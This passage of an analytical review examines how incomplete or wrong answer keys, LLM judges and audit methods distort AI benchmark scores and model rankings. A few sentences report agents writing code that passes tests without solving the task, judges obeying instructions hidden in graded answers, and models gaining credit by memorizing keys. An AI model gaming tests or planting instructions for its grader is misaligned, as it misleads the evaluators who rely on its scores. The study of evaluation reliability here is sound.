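| Judge with the key only, five-point scale | 16.1% | 7.1% |
| FactForm | 8.2% | 7.3% |

Correct answers lost half as much credit with FactForm as with the five-point judge, and wrong answers got hardly any more. FactForm gave wrong answers noticeably more credit than the yes-or-no judge did.

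The questions came from two sets of short factual questions, and the key could be wrong or out of date as well as incomplete, so the results don't measure performance on alternative answers alone. FactForm may struggle with some alternative answers because it searches from the question alone. This keeps a wrong answer from influencing the search, but the note may mention only the best-known answer. For the question about the owner of Rodney Crowell's record label, a note that named only Warner could lead the judge to treat Sony as contradicted. The judges in A²Search instead read the search record behind each answer, which gives an obscure answer a better chance of being accepted, but the record may leave out evidence against it.

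Using several judges doesn't solve this problem by itself. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* takes the majority verdict of three judges from different companies, which reduces the influence of any one model's bias. But Feng and colleagues point out that averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share. Three judges that follow the same short key can all reject the same valid answer.

A judge model may also depart from the answer key even when told to follow it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 models to grade by them. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It often rejected answers that matched the reference because they conflicted with its own knowledge. More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. GPT-5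 followed the references much more closely, and its accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points.

A judge that strictly follows a wrong key will reject correct answers, and one that strictly follows an incomplete key may do the same. GPT-5's adherence to the key carries this risk, even though people who want a fixed key will see it as an improvement. The experiment used wrong references, not incomplete ones, so it doesn't show how often the judges that followed the key less strictly would have accepted a valid answer that the key omitted.

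### Questions with no known answer

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has no answer key because its 500 questions had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. It instead uses "validators", sequences of prompts in which models look for errors in a proposed answer. The validators are meant to filter out bad answers before people review the rest.

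To measure the validators' accuracy, Nie and colleagues used 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, and hid the key from the validators. The reported percentages imply that 65 of the 500 proposed answers were correct:

| Validator | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a simple prompt | 59 of 65 | 386 of 435 |
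| Two models, several checks, unanimous approval | 16 of 65 | 24 of 435 |

The simple prompt approved almost everything. The stricter validator rejected most of the wrong answers, but also three-quarters of the correct ones, and 60% of the answers it approved were wrong. Its accuracy was 85.4%, lower than the 87% it would have achieved by rejecting every answer. Accuracy is therefore a misleading measure of a checker when few answers are correct.

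Of the unsolved questions, 144 had answers that passed validation. By publication, people had checked the answers to 91 of these and confirmed that ten were correct. The validators often failed to detect references to publications that don't exist. Even ten solutions are useful to the people who asked the questions, so an error-prone filter can be worthwhile when people review the answers that pass.

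Validators are much less useful for ranking models. When Nie and colleagues used six validators to rank five models on questions with known answers, the order changed erratically, and four of the five came first under at least one validator. Simple validators also overrated answers from their own model or its close relatives. The strongest validator largely removed this bias and produced the correct ranking, but without a key nobody would know which ranking to trust.

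These models are now old, and current ones should be better at finding errors. Some fields also have stronger checks. Nie and colleagues mention Lean, a program that can verify a mathematical proof once someone has written it in a formal language. But a judge checking the title of a half-remembered novel still has to weigh the evidence.

### Weighing false rejections against wrong acceptances

Whether a strict key or a lenient checker gives a better score depends partly on how many answers are correct. Suppose a strict grader accepts 85% of valid answers and 2% of wrong ones, while a lenient grader accepts 98% and 15%. The formula for measured accuracy, c·h + (1 − c)·f, gives these scores:

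| Model's true correctness | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.6% | 31.6% |
| 90% | 76.7% | 89.7% |

The strict grader gives the weak model a nearly accurate score but scores the strong one far too low. The lenient grader is nearly accurate for the strong model and overstates the weak model's score by more than half. On a new, difficult benchmark, most answers are wrong, so false acceptances matter more. As models improve and more of their answers are correct, false rejections matter more.

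Because h − f is 0.83 for both graders, they would separate two models equally well if each grader's error rates were the same for every model. The choice of grader would then matter mainly to readers who want to know how often a model is right.

Equal error rates are less likely when models can learn what a grader accepts. Guan and colleagues found that agents often wrote code that passed the tests without properly solving the task. *SoK* cites evidence that LLM judges favor long answers and can obey instructions hidden in the answer they are grading. Models can rarely exploit false rejections in the same way, unless they have memorized the key. Developers therefore have more reason to avoid false acceptances when they train on a checker's verdicts than when they use them for a one-time measurement.

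A key can also be exploitable when an LLM judge applies it. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign that judges with the key favored their own answers, but they did not test responses written to deceive the judge, or whether a vague response or one that lists several candidates would be marked correct.

### Replies from supporters of a fixed key

Supporters of a fixed key can point out that the case for checking is weakest when the key is complete. On answers that the dataset marked correct, a yes-or-no judge with only the key had an average error of 19.2%, compared with 24.4% for FactForm, which also cost about four times as much per answer. Feng and colleagues themselves conclude that matching is hard to beat when the key is complete and current. On problems with whole-number answers, a judge with a key has little room for error. In the 70,431 comparisons in *KCSAT-ML*, the judge was more lenient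 than the rules 351 times and stricter 132 times.

This argument for matching is strong for arithmetic and carefully written single-answer questions. It is weaker for older datasets, where the key may be incomplete and nobody knows which questions are affected.

They can also argue that a fixed key makes results easier to reproduce. A company can change or withdraw a judge model, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their dependence on Anthropic's Claude exposes their benchmark to this risk. FactForm's verdicts also differed more between two judge models than the verdicts of judges that used only the key did. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, FactForm no longer had a lower average error than the other graders.

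Builders can avoid some of these changes by using a program or a downloadable model as the grader and publishing its exact version. Chandak and colleagues found that even small downloadable models were good at matching, but they may not be good at checking without a key, which requires more knowledge. Consistency also has limited value when the grader is wrong. A test that requires a function name that isn't in the problem statement will reject the same working solutions on every run.

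The hardest problem for checkers is that a judge may be less accurate on a subject than the model it grades. An expert's answer key can stop the judge from accepting a plausible mistake. Without a key, the judge may also reject a correct answer that it can't interpret. Searching for outside evidence helps, but only if someone has recorded the relevant fact and the search finds it.

FactForm combines checking with matching, so a judge needs outside evidence only for answers that don't match the key. This keeps most of the reliability of matching and lets unlisted answers earn credit. When an answer differs from the key, the note doesn't cover it, and the judge is unsure, FactForm gives it about half credit. That may keep the average score reasonable, but someone still has to find out whether the answer is right.

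## The case for correcting the key after models have answered

A model's answer is often the first sign that a key is incomplete. A question's writer can't foresee every valid answer, and a search before release will find only some of the ones they missed. Once the benchmark is public, dozens of models attempt every question, and some of their unexpected answers will be right. Supporters of later correction therefore treat a new key as a draft that strong models' answers can help improve.

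The argument for correcting the key after models have answered is that it is easier to check that one proposed answer is valid than to confirm that no other answer is. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a benchmark of 500 questions on roughly 500,000 generated documents from a fictional technology company. Sun and colleagues built many of the questions from a single document each, and that document became the key's source. In a collection of that size, another document may answer the question equally well or better, so they call the key's entries "revisable hypotheses".

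### Revising a key without losing comparisons

The correction procedure in EnterpriseRAG-Bench begins when a system retrieves documents that the key doesn't list:

1. Three LLM judges each label every listed and newly retrieved document as required, relevant but unnecessary, or invalid.
2. The judges vote. A listed document keeps its place unless a majority calls it invalid, and a new one enters the key only if a majority calls it required.
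3. If the set of required documents has changed, the program generates a new stored answer and a new list of facts from it.

These rules are designed to favor the old key. The process also stops, and the old labels stand, if even one judge's labels match them. If each judge independently recognizes a needed correction 80% of the time, all three will recognize it only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time, so about half of the needed corrections would fail. This is reasonable if most challenges to the key are mistaken, but it leaves many errors in the key if most are right.

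People who want a fixed key object that scores lose their meaning when the key keeps changing. Sun and colleagues answer this by scoring every leaderboard entry against the key from the initial release. They save corrections for later versions and don't rescore anything within a version. Two systems tested months apart can then be compared, though known errors in the key affect both scores until the next version appears.

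A confirmed second answer doesn't always belong in the key. Some question types in EnterpriseRAG-Bench require exactly one source document, so a question with two has to be removed. Another option is to rewrite the question, as *Bathys* does by sending a generated question that fails its checks back for repair, along with any competing answer found. One of its examples asks for the release year of a film featuring Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine, and describes each actor through another role. Together the clues lead to *The Dark Knight Rises*, but any two of the actors have made other films together. If rewriting made a clue too vague, the builder could restore the lost detail instead of accepting more films.

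### Questions that better models fail

MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, has about 14,000 items, so reviewing them all by hand would be very expensive. Truong and colleagues rank questions by how suspicious their results look and send the most suspicious to experts. If a question is sound, models that do well on other questions should get it right more often than models that do badly. If the key is wrong, better models may lose credit for the right answer, while weaker ones sometimes pick the listed answer by chance.

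To measure this, they use the tetrachoric correlation, a statistic for pairs of right-or-wrong results. It assumes that each result depends on a hidden continuous quantity, roughly how well the model can handle that question, and that the model succeeds when this quantity passes a threshold. The statistic is the value of the correlation between the two hidden quantities that best explains the observed counts.

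Suppose 80 models answer questions A and B, and 40 get each one right. If 30 models get both right and 30 get both wrong, the correlation is about 0.71. If only 10 get both right and 10 get both wrong, it is about −0.71, because models that get one question right now usually get the other wrong. Truong and colleagues average each question's correlations with all the others. Reviewers first examine the questions with the lowest averages.

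The method has a theoretical justification. If a model's total score captures everything the benchmark reveals about its ability, its chance of answering a question correctly must follow the Rasch model,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

This chance rises with ability on every question, so no two questions should be negatively correlated. But real benchmarks often test several skills, and a sound question about a skill that the best models lack could also be negatively correlated with other questions, so a person has to read it before anyone changes the key.

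Truong and colleagues had experts review the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that other researchers had already revised, the method led the expert to 16 more faulty questions. The results improved with more models and more varied ones, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations.

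Some of these faults lie in the grading or the question rather than in missing answers. One GSM8K question asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a review of the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were faulty. Of these, 28 had grading problems of this sort, one was ambiguous, and one had a wrong key. Some medical questions in MMLU ask for the "second most common" of something without giving a place or year, so several answers may be valid.

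The correlation will probably also catch wrong keys more reliably than missing alternatives. Suppose a question has two valid answers and the key lists one. Strong models know both and pick one at random, so they earn credit half the time. Half of the weak models know the listed answer, and none know the other. Both groups score 50%, so the correlation is near zero, whereas a wrong key usually makes it clearly negative.

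Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a related method that estimates each model's ability and each question's properties together. It then checks whether the results better fit a pattern in which stronger models are increasingly right or increasingly wrong. They applied it to 114 models and seven benchmarks, some of which involve choosing the better of two responses. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% were mislabeled.

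### When every model disagrees with the key

Correlation can't help with a question that every model fails, because the scores on it don't vary. But if many models choose the same option and the key lists another, the key may be wrong.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models' answers to find errors in MMLU's answer key, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions. On 69 of these, all 12 models gave the same answer, but it differed from the key. The key was wrong in 63 cases, and the other six remain unresolved. An expert review called MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of the 63.

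One question is about a US consumer who buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) would fall. All 12 models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same. The models were right, because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

Almost all of these questions had a wrong key rather than a key that omitted other correct answers. The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the 63 cases. In another, none of the options was fully correct, and in the last, experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had given. Requiring all 12 models to agree probably favors finding wrong keys, because if the key's answer and another option were equally good, at least one model would often pick the key's answer and the question would not be flagged.

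The method also missed many wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the questions compared, and the models were not unanimous against the original key in 51 of those cases, or about 60% according to EconoTimes. If both reviews covered all 5,406 questions, their overlap gives a rough estimate of the total number of wrong keys, by the same calculation that compares two searches for valid answers. MMLU-Redux found 85 wrong keys and the unanimity method found 63, with 34 in common, so the estimate is 85 × 63 / 34 ≈ 158. The two reviews together found 114, which would leave about 44 undetected. As with those searches, the true total is probably higher.

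*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of 12 models on four medical benchmarks, also counted alternatives separately. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 questions without knowing how any model had answered. For each question, it chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, reexamined all 136 objections and withdrew 11. The table counts the remaining 125.

| Questions | Reviewed | Wrong or outdated key | Equally good alternative | Ambiguous or flawed |
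|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all 12 models | 107 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| Solved by all 12 models | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Where the leading models disagreed, questions with another correct answer outnumbered those with wrong or outdated keys by more than two to one, as one would expect if models split between two defensible options. A review limited to unanimous objections would have left out all the questions on which the models disagreed.

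These figures also show that agreement among models against a key is weaker evidence of a fault than the MMLU result suggests. In 94 of the questions that all 12 models missed, at least eight chose the same option. The audit found a fault in 59 of them (63%), and the reviewer's own answer matched the models' in only 45. The 35 questions where it found no fault may simply be hard ones that the models get wrong in the same way. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a hand check of three suspect questions. For one, independent evidence supported the view that the key was wrong. Another was ambiguous, and the third only had a duplicated wrong option.

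The difference may come partly from the reviewers, since people judged the MMLU disputes and a model judged the medical ones. No clinician has confirmed the model's decisions. The difference may also come from the subject, since medical questions often ask for the "best" next step, which can be disputed.

### Faulty keys and wrong choices in BrowseComp

BrowseComp's questions, which writers built backward from an answer, are harder to audit because there is no list of options. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, found faults with a tool that they had designed to improve search agents. It works as follows:

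1. A model divides the question into smaller checks, one for each requirement.
2. It searches for evidence on each proposed answer and labels every check "supported", "not found" or "contradicted".
3. The answer's score is the share of checks with the label "supported".

In the invented question whose clues fit both *The Lamp Room* and a film shot in Dublin, both films would score 100%, which would reveal the second answer. If the listed film failed one check, the record would show which clue to look at. Zhao and colleagues applied the tool to 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp that uses a fixed set of documents, and found ten errors. Some listed answers didn't meet every requirement, and some questions had more than one answer that did.

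Ten in 200 is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. The true rate of missing alternatives could be higher, because in normal use the tool stops as soon as one answer passes every check. If it reaches the listed answer first, it doesn't search for another. A requirement with no supporting evidence may still be true, particularly when the search covers a limited set of documents, so "not found" is a reason to investigate the key, but a much weaker one than "contradicted".

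Faulty keys don't explain most failures on these benchmarks, though. *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines BrowseComp questions that GPT-5 was marked wrong on. In 58% of them, the listed answer appeared in the search record, but the model submitted a different answer. The paper concludes that the main difficulty is choosing among candidates the search has already found.

This finding doesn't show that the key was right in every case. If a question has two valid answers, a thorough search may find both, and a model that picks the unlisted one will also be counted in the 58%. To tell such answers from wrong ones, someone would have to check whether each submitted answer meets all the question's requirements.

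A better argument comes from a multi-agent system built by Yoon and colleagues. It keeps some agents from seeing the others' findings while they search, and it has reviewers test a candidate answer before the team accepts it. Using Qwen 3.5-27B, it scored 82.6% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 70.6% for an existing multi-agent system with the same model. Removing the review steps lowered its score by 5.9 points. Both systems were graded against the same key, so the older system failed on at least 12% of the questions even though the same model could find and choose the listed answer.

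As scores rise, faulty questions account for a larger share of the remaining failures. With GPT-5, the system reached 88.3% on the 830 questions, leaving about 97 failures. If 5% of the questions are faulty, there are about 42 of them, and they would account for up to 43% of the failures if GPT-5 matched none of their keys. A researcher who studied the failures to learn about GPT-5's weaknesses would then often be studying the benchmark's errors instead.

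### Why reviewing only failures raises scores

Most of these methods begin with answers that a grader has marked wrong. On single-answer questions, adding a valid answer to the key can make a rejected answer accepted, but never the reverse. Correcting the key for a question that every model failed can't lower any model's score either. In the MMLU comparison, a model that gave the shared answer to all 61 questions where that answer was correct would gain 61 / 5,406 = 1.1 points. When *From Small to Large* left out the 125 questions with faults, every model's accuracy rose by two to three points.

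A rise like this may be fully deserved, but it doesn't show that the new score is right. In the formula for measured accuracy, c·h + (1 − c)·f, a perfect review of failures would raise the acceptance rate h to 1 and leave f, the share of wrong answers that earn credit, where it was. The score would then be

c + (1 − c)·f

which is never below the true correctness c. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and the grader accepts 85% of its valid answers and 10% of its wrong ones. The original score is 62.5%, which is 7.5 points too low. After the review it is 73%, or 3 points too high. The corrected score is closer, but it now flatters the model. With f at 2%, the overstatement would be only 0.6 points.

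The important question is how often models match a wrong key. They will do so often if they share a misconception with the question writer or have memorized the key. Anyone who reads only the responses marked wrong will miss these cases, because responses that match the key get full marks.

An audit of every question avoids that gap. The review of generated software-engineering questions in *Before They Can Solve*, which classified 43.2% as invalid, covered the whole set, whatever models had answered. The rate varied greatly between the four parts of the set:

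| Task | Questions | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the patch that fixes a fault | 232 | 27.2% |
| Choose the next step of a plan | 243 | 33.3% |
| Choose a patch to the tests | 1,060 | 42.5% |
| Choose how to handle an error | 147 | 90.5% |

One question from the last group is about how a set of data was processed, but the keyed answer is to reinstall software. A model therefore earns credit for an answer that doesn't address the question. The audit classifies this question as invalid, along with the one whose options A and C were identical, so the 43.2% doesn't separate wrong keys from keys that merely left out an equally good option. The audit also relied on automated review, which included running code where necessary, and a stricter or looser reviewer might have produced a different figure.

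Across ten finished models, scores on the error-handling questions still had a correlation of 0.87 with later results on SWE-bench Verified. Better models were evidently better at picking the designated option even when it was wrong or wasn't the only right answer. A high score on such questions is therefore poor evidence that their keys are correct.

### Errors that models share

Using models to judge disputed keys assumes that the models don't all make the same mistake, but they often do. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed. On three benchmarks, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong according to the key. On MedXpertQA, whose questions are at the frontier of expert knowledge, 79% were. Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the keys, but these probably don't explain most of the 79%. Agreement against the key is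 therefore least reliable on the hardest questions, whose keys are also the hardest for people to check.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. When two of them missed the same question, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers among questions. Faulty keys inflate the higher figures somewhat, because two models that both give the correct answer are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong. Still, the votes of three such models are clearly not independent.

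Models can also agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified the reasons for students' mistakes in mathematics tutoring. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.76 to 0.78 among the models but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the human consensus.

Telling a model to argue the other side may not help much. In *Unanimously Wrong*, a devil's-advocate instruction overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving the models retrieved documents with evidence against the answer worked better, but it overturned only 14% to 27% of the wrong answers, along with 3% to 6% of the right ones.

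A model that reviews the answer key can also favor other models from its own family. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), which tests whether models can produce a word from its definition, had Llama 3.1 70B rebuild the lists of acceptable answers for 299 English items. The new lists included a model's most common answer for 9% to 28% of the items it had originally failed, and the rates were highest for Llama models. The researchers had expected this because related models tend to phrase answers similarly. If one company's model corrects a key, that company's other models may gain the most, even if every added answer is valid.

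### What a two-sided audit would need

An audit that can lower scores as well as raise them has to include questions that models passed. A random sample of these is enough, but a small sample is weak evidence. In *From Small to Large*, the auditor checked 60 of the 1,448 questions that all 12 models had solved and found no faults. When a sample of n questions contains no faults, the 95% upper limit on the true fault rate is about 3/n. Here that is 5%, so up to about 70 of the 1,448 questions could have faults. Lowering the limit to 1% would take a sample of about 300 questions with no faults.

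Land and Bikel also report that about 3% of the items their method didn't flag were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 81% of the flagged ones. At these rates, if a method flagged 500 items in a benchmark of 10,000, 405 of the flagged items and 285 of the rest would be faulty. A team that fixed only the flagged items would leave 41% of the faults in place.

Reviewers should answer each question before they see the key and without knowing whether models got it right. Otherwise they may look harder for faults in the questions that models failed. They also need outside evidence such as textbooks, original documents or working code, and at least some reviewers should be human experts in the subject. If models do the first review, using several from different companies would limit the family effect but can't remove errors they all share.

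Rescoring also has to include the responses that originally passed. In *Knowing Without Naming*, the rebuilt list was identical to the original for 61% of the English items and added answers without removing any for another 28%. The remaining 11% lost at least one answer, so a response that once passed could now fail. The researchers rescored every response, because rechecking only the original failures would have missed any passes that became failures.

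The audit should record wrong keys and missing alternatives separately, because the remedies differ. Evaluators should replace a wrong key and remove credit from models that matched it. They can fix a missing alternative by adding it to the key, which leaves existing credit unchanged, or by clarifying the question, which requires running the models again. Some disputes will stay open, as six did in the MMLU comparison. Evaluators can score those questions both ways and report the range. The six would change the score by only 0.1 points for a model that gave the shared answer.

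## Whether a faulty key changes the ranking of models

Audits are expensive, and many people who read benchmark results only want to know which model is better. If a faulty key lowers every model's score in the same proportion, it is still good enough for them. If it lowers some scores by a larger proportion than others, they may choose the wrong model.

How large the difference has to be depends on how far apart the models are. When a grader credits almost no wrong answers, a model's score is roughly its true correctness c times the acceptance rate h for its valid answers. A better model (1) then scores below a worse one (2) only if

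h₁ / h₂ < c₂ / c₁

If the two models are right 90% and 50% of the time, their ranking stays the same unless the better model's acceptance rate is less than 56% of the other's. If they are right 90% and 88% of the time, the ranking reverses even if the better model's acceptance rate is only 3% lower than the other's.

### FrontierMath before and after its audit

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The first version had 350 problems, and Epoch AI's estimate of how many were faulty later rose sharply. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the estimate at the original release as 7%. Second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, a rate Epoch AI compared to that of ImageNet,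 a well-known set of labeled photographs. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath on June 12, 2026. According to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the new version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed similar.

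Epoch AI did not break the 42% down by type of fault. Its earlier definition of a faulty problem covered fatal ambiguities in the problem statement and mistakes in the answer key or the checking script. Only the ambiguities could give a problem a second valid answer, so the audit is better evidence about wrong keys than about incomplete ones.

OpenAI's launch announcements include scores for the same models on both versions, with the first version's scores in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* and the second's in *GPT‑5.6* (2026). On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.5 rose from 51.7% to 85.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 36.9% to 59.6%. GPT-5.5 stayed ahead, and its lead grew from 14.8 points to 25.7.

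Dividing each old score by the new one gives a rough acceptance rate of 61% for GPT-5.5 and 62% for Gemini. The rates are so close because the faulty problems were, in effect, impossible to pass. In Tiers 1 to 3, 172 of the 300 problems, or 57%, needed no change. A model that was equally good at both kinds of problem but earned no credit on the rest would have had an old score equal to 57% of its new one. This predicts old scores of 48.9% for GPT-5.5 and 34.2% for Gemini, and both models actually scored just under three points more. When the key has the wrong answer to a hard mathematics problem, few models of any strength will happen to give the same wrong answer, so the fault lowers each model's score in proportion to its ability.

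This is the best evidence for keeping a fixed key, since the models' ranking stayed the same despite faults in two-fifths of the problems. But the direct comparison covers only two models, and OpenAI published the two sets of scores months apart, so the settings may have differed.

GPT-5.5's results on Tier 4 suggest that something besides the key changed. Its score rose from 35.4% (17 of 48 private problems) to 72.5% in version 2, which has 41 private problems. Even if none of the seven removed problems was among the 17 and GPT-5.5 solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have 29 of 41, or 70.7%, slightly below the reported score. It is also unlikely to have solved every corrected problem when it had solved at most 17 of the other 29. Some of the rise therefore probably came from different settings or luck in a new run.

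The scores themselves look reliable. OpenAI's first table gives GPT-5.4 Pro 38.0% on Tier 4, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* also reports 38%. OpenAI's second table gives Claude Fable 5 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 87.8% on Tier 4, and Epoch AI reports 87% and 88%.

Tier 4 is also too small to rank models with similar scores, even with a correct key. Each of its 48 problems is worth 2.1 percentage points. In OpenAI's first table, GPT-5.5 Pro led with 39.6% and GPT-5.5 came third with 35.4%, a difference of two problems.

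An earlier and much smaller correction did favor one company, OpenAI. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. The grader for one problem was faulty, and regrading the old answers gave credit to GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2. The statement of the other problem was wrong, so Epoch AI reran the corrected version on every model that had scored over 10%, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it. These two gained up to 4.2 points each, and no other company's models gained any.

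That is a substantial change on a benchmark where GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 31%, up from 19%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The correction widened OpenAI's lead instead of reversing it, as one would expect when a fault hurts only the models that can solve the problem. With two problems, such a gain can easily go to one company by chance, but with 147 the gains are more likely to even out.

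OpenAI's access to FrontierMath solutions could in principle have favored its own models, because a model trained on those solutions could match a wrong key and gain credit that its rivals couldn't get. OpenAI funded the benchmark, and at the time of the GPT-5.4 tests it had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. The scores show no clear sign of such an advantage. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant.

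### Short answers about images

The models tested on FrontierMath mostly had scores that were far apart. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when scores are closer, using questions about images. The study collected 37,033 answers that the official graders of six benchmarks had marked wrong, all but 676 of them from four open-weight models. One question asks which airline a photographed jet belongs to, and a model that answered "Air France" got no credit because the key held "Airfrance". A language model then judged each of the collected answers again, seeing the question, the key and the answer, but not the image.

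The judge accepted 31.5% of the rejected answers, and a second judge accepted 33.7%. People who reviewed 570 of the answers agreed with 97.6% of the first judge's acceptances. The acceptance rate varied widely between benchmarks. On ST-VQA, which is about text in photographs, 28% to 48% of each open-weight model's rejected answers were acceptable. On the machine-written half of ChartQA, whose answers are mostly numbers, the figure was 0% to 4%.

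Both judges compared answers with the key, so they mainly gave credit to correct answers written in a different form and would still have rejected most alternative answers. The study therefore measures only the mildest kind of fault, but even that changed the order of the four open-weight models on two of the six benchmarks. One pair of neighboring models changed places on TextVQA, and one pair did on DocVQA, which covers scanned documents. The table shows those pairs and the closest pair on ST-VQA. The acceptance rate is the official score divided by the corrected score, which assumes that the official grader credited no wrong answers.

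| Benchmark | Model | Official score | Corrected score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | Llama 3.2 | 84.0% | 87.4% | 96.1% |
| TextVQA | InternVL3 | 82.7% | 87.5% | 94.5% |
| DocVQA | InternVL3 | 93.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| DocVQA | Llama 3.2 | 91.9% | 94.8% | 96.9% |
| ST-VQA | Gemma 3 | 71.6% | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| ST-VQA | Llama 3.2 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 89.2% |

Neither swap shows that the model that moved ahead is better, because the corrected gaps of 0.1 and 0.2 points are too small to be meaningful with about 5,000 questions per benchmark and an imperfect judge. The correction does show that the two official leads, of 1.3 and 1.4 points, probably came from the grading. A buyer who chose Llama 3.2 for its TextVQA score would therefore have chosen it because its answers happened to be worded like the key.

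On ST-VQA the order stayed the same, but Gemma 3's lead over Llama 3.2 grew from 1.4 points to 3.7. A faulty key can therefore misstate the gap between models without changing their order. An evaluator also can't apply one fixed correction across datasets, because the models' acceptance rates don't follow a consistent pattern. InternVL3's rate was higher than Llama 3.2's on DocVQA but lower on TextVQA.

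Ye and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only on samples of 200 or 500 questions per benchmark. On TextVQA, GPT-5.4 rose from fourth of the six models to second after correction. Its score on those 500 questions has a margin of error of about three points, so the change in rank is only suggestive.

The prompt had a larger effect than any of these corrections. Qwen2.5-VL came first on TextVQA with 84.3%. When Ye and colleagues changed the instruction to a similar request for "a brief, exact answer", its answers grew longer and its score fell to 25.8%, below the weakest model's 76.6% under the original prompt. With another wording it scored 89.2%. A grader that compares text strictly rewards models that happen to use the expected format, and a small change to the instructions can change which models do.

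### Health records with several reference answers

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment on alternative answers, as opposed to differently worded ones. The benchmark, BRIE, has 508 questions that a doctor might ask about a patient's history when admitting them to the hospital. A language model generated the questions and reference answers from clinical notes, and physicians reviewed them. Each reference answer is based on a list of facts, with a median of five, and an LLM judge scores each response's key recall on that list.

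Such questions often have several reasonable readings. A doctor who asks about earlier treatment for a rash, for instance, may want the last few months or the patient's whole history. For 100 of the questions, Cahoon and colleagues generated narrower versions that specified details such as the time period or clinical focus, each with its own answer. Four physicians accepted a version only if its answer was also a correct response to the original question. They found at least one further valid reading for 87 of the 100, and those questions had about three each.

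Cahoon and colleagues then rescored existing responses against all the valid references and kept each response's best score. Average key recall rose by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking covered nine models, each tested with up to five ways of finding the relevant notes. The best and worst systems stayed first and last, but the order in between changed. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6, given up to 180,000 tokens of the most recent notes, rose from tenth to fourth.

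The systems near the top were so close together that a difference of a few hundredths in recall was enough to pass several at once, so the jump of six places is less large than it sounds. When the models received as many recent notes as would fit, Kimi and two versions of Qwen each had a recall of about 0.74, between Claude Opus 4.7's 0.78 and GPT-5.4's 0.72.

The rise of 0.12 probably overstates how much the single reference had lowered scores, because taking the best of several scores raises the result even when the differences are random. If a response's score varied by chance between references with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of four scores would average about 0.10 above the mean. Cahoon and colleagues call taking the best score the most optimistic way to score. A fairer test would ask the model which reading it used, or fix the reading before scoring.

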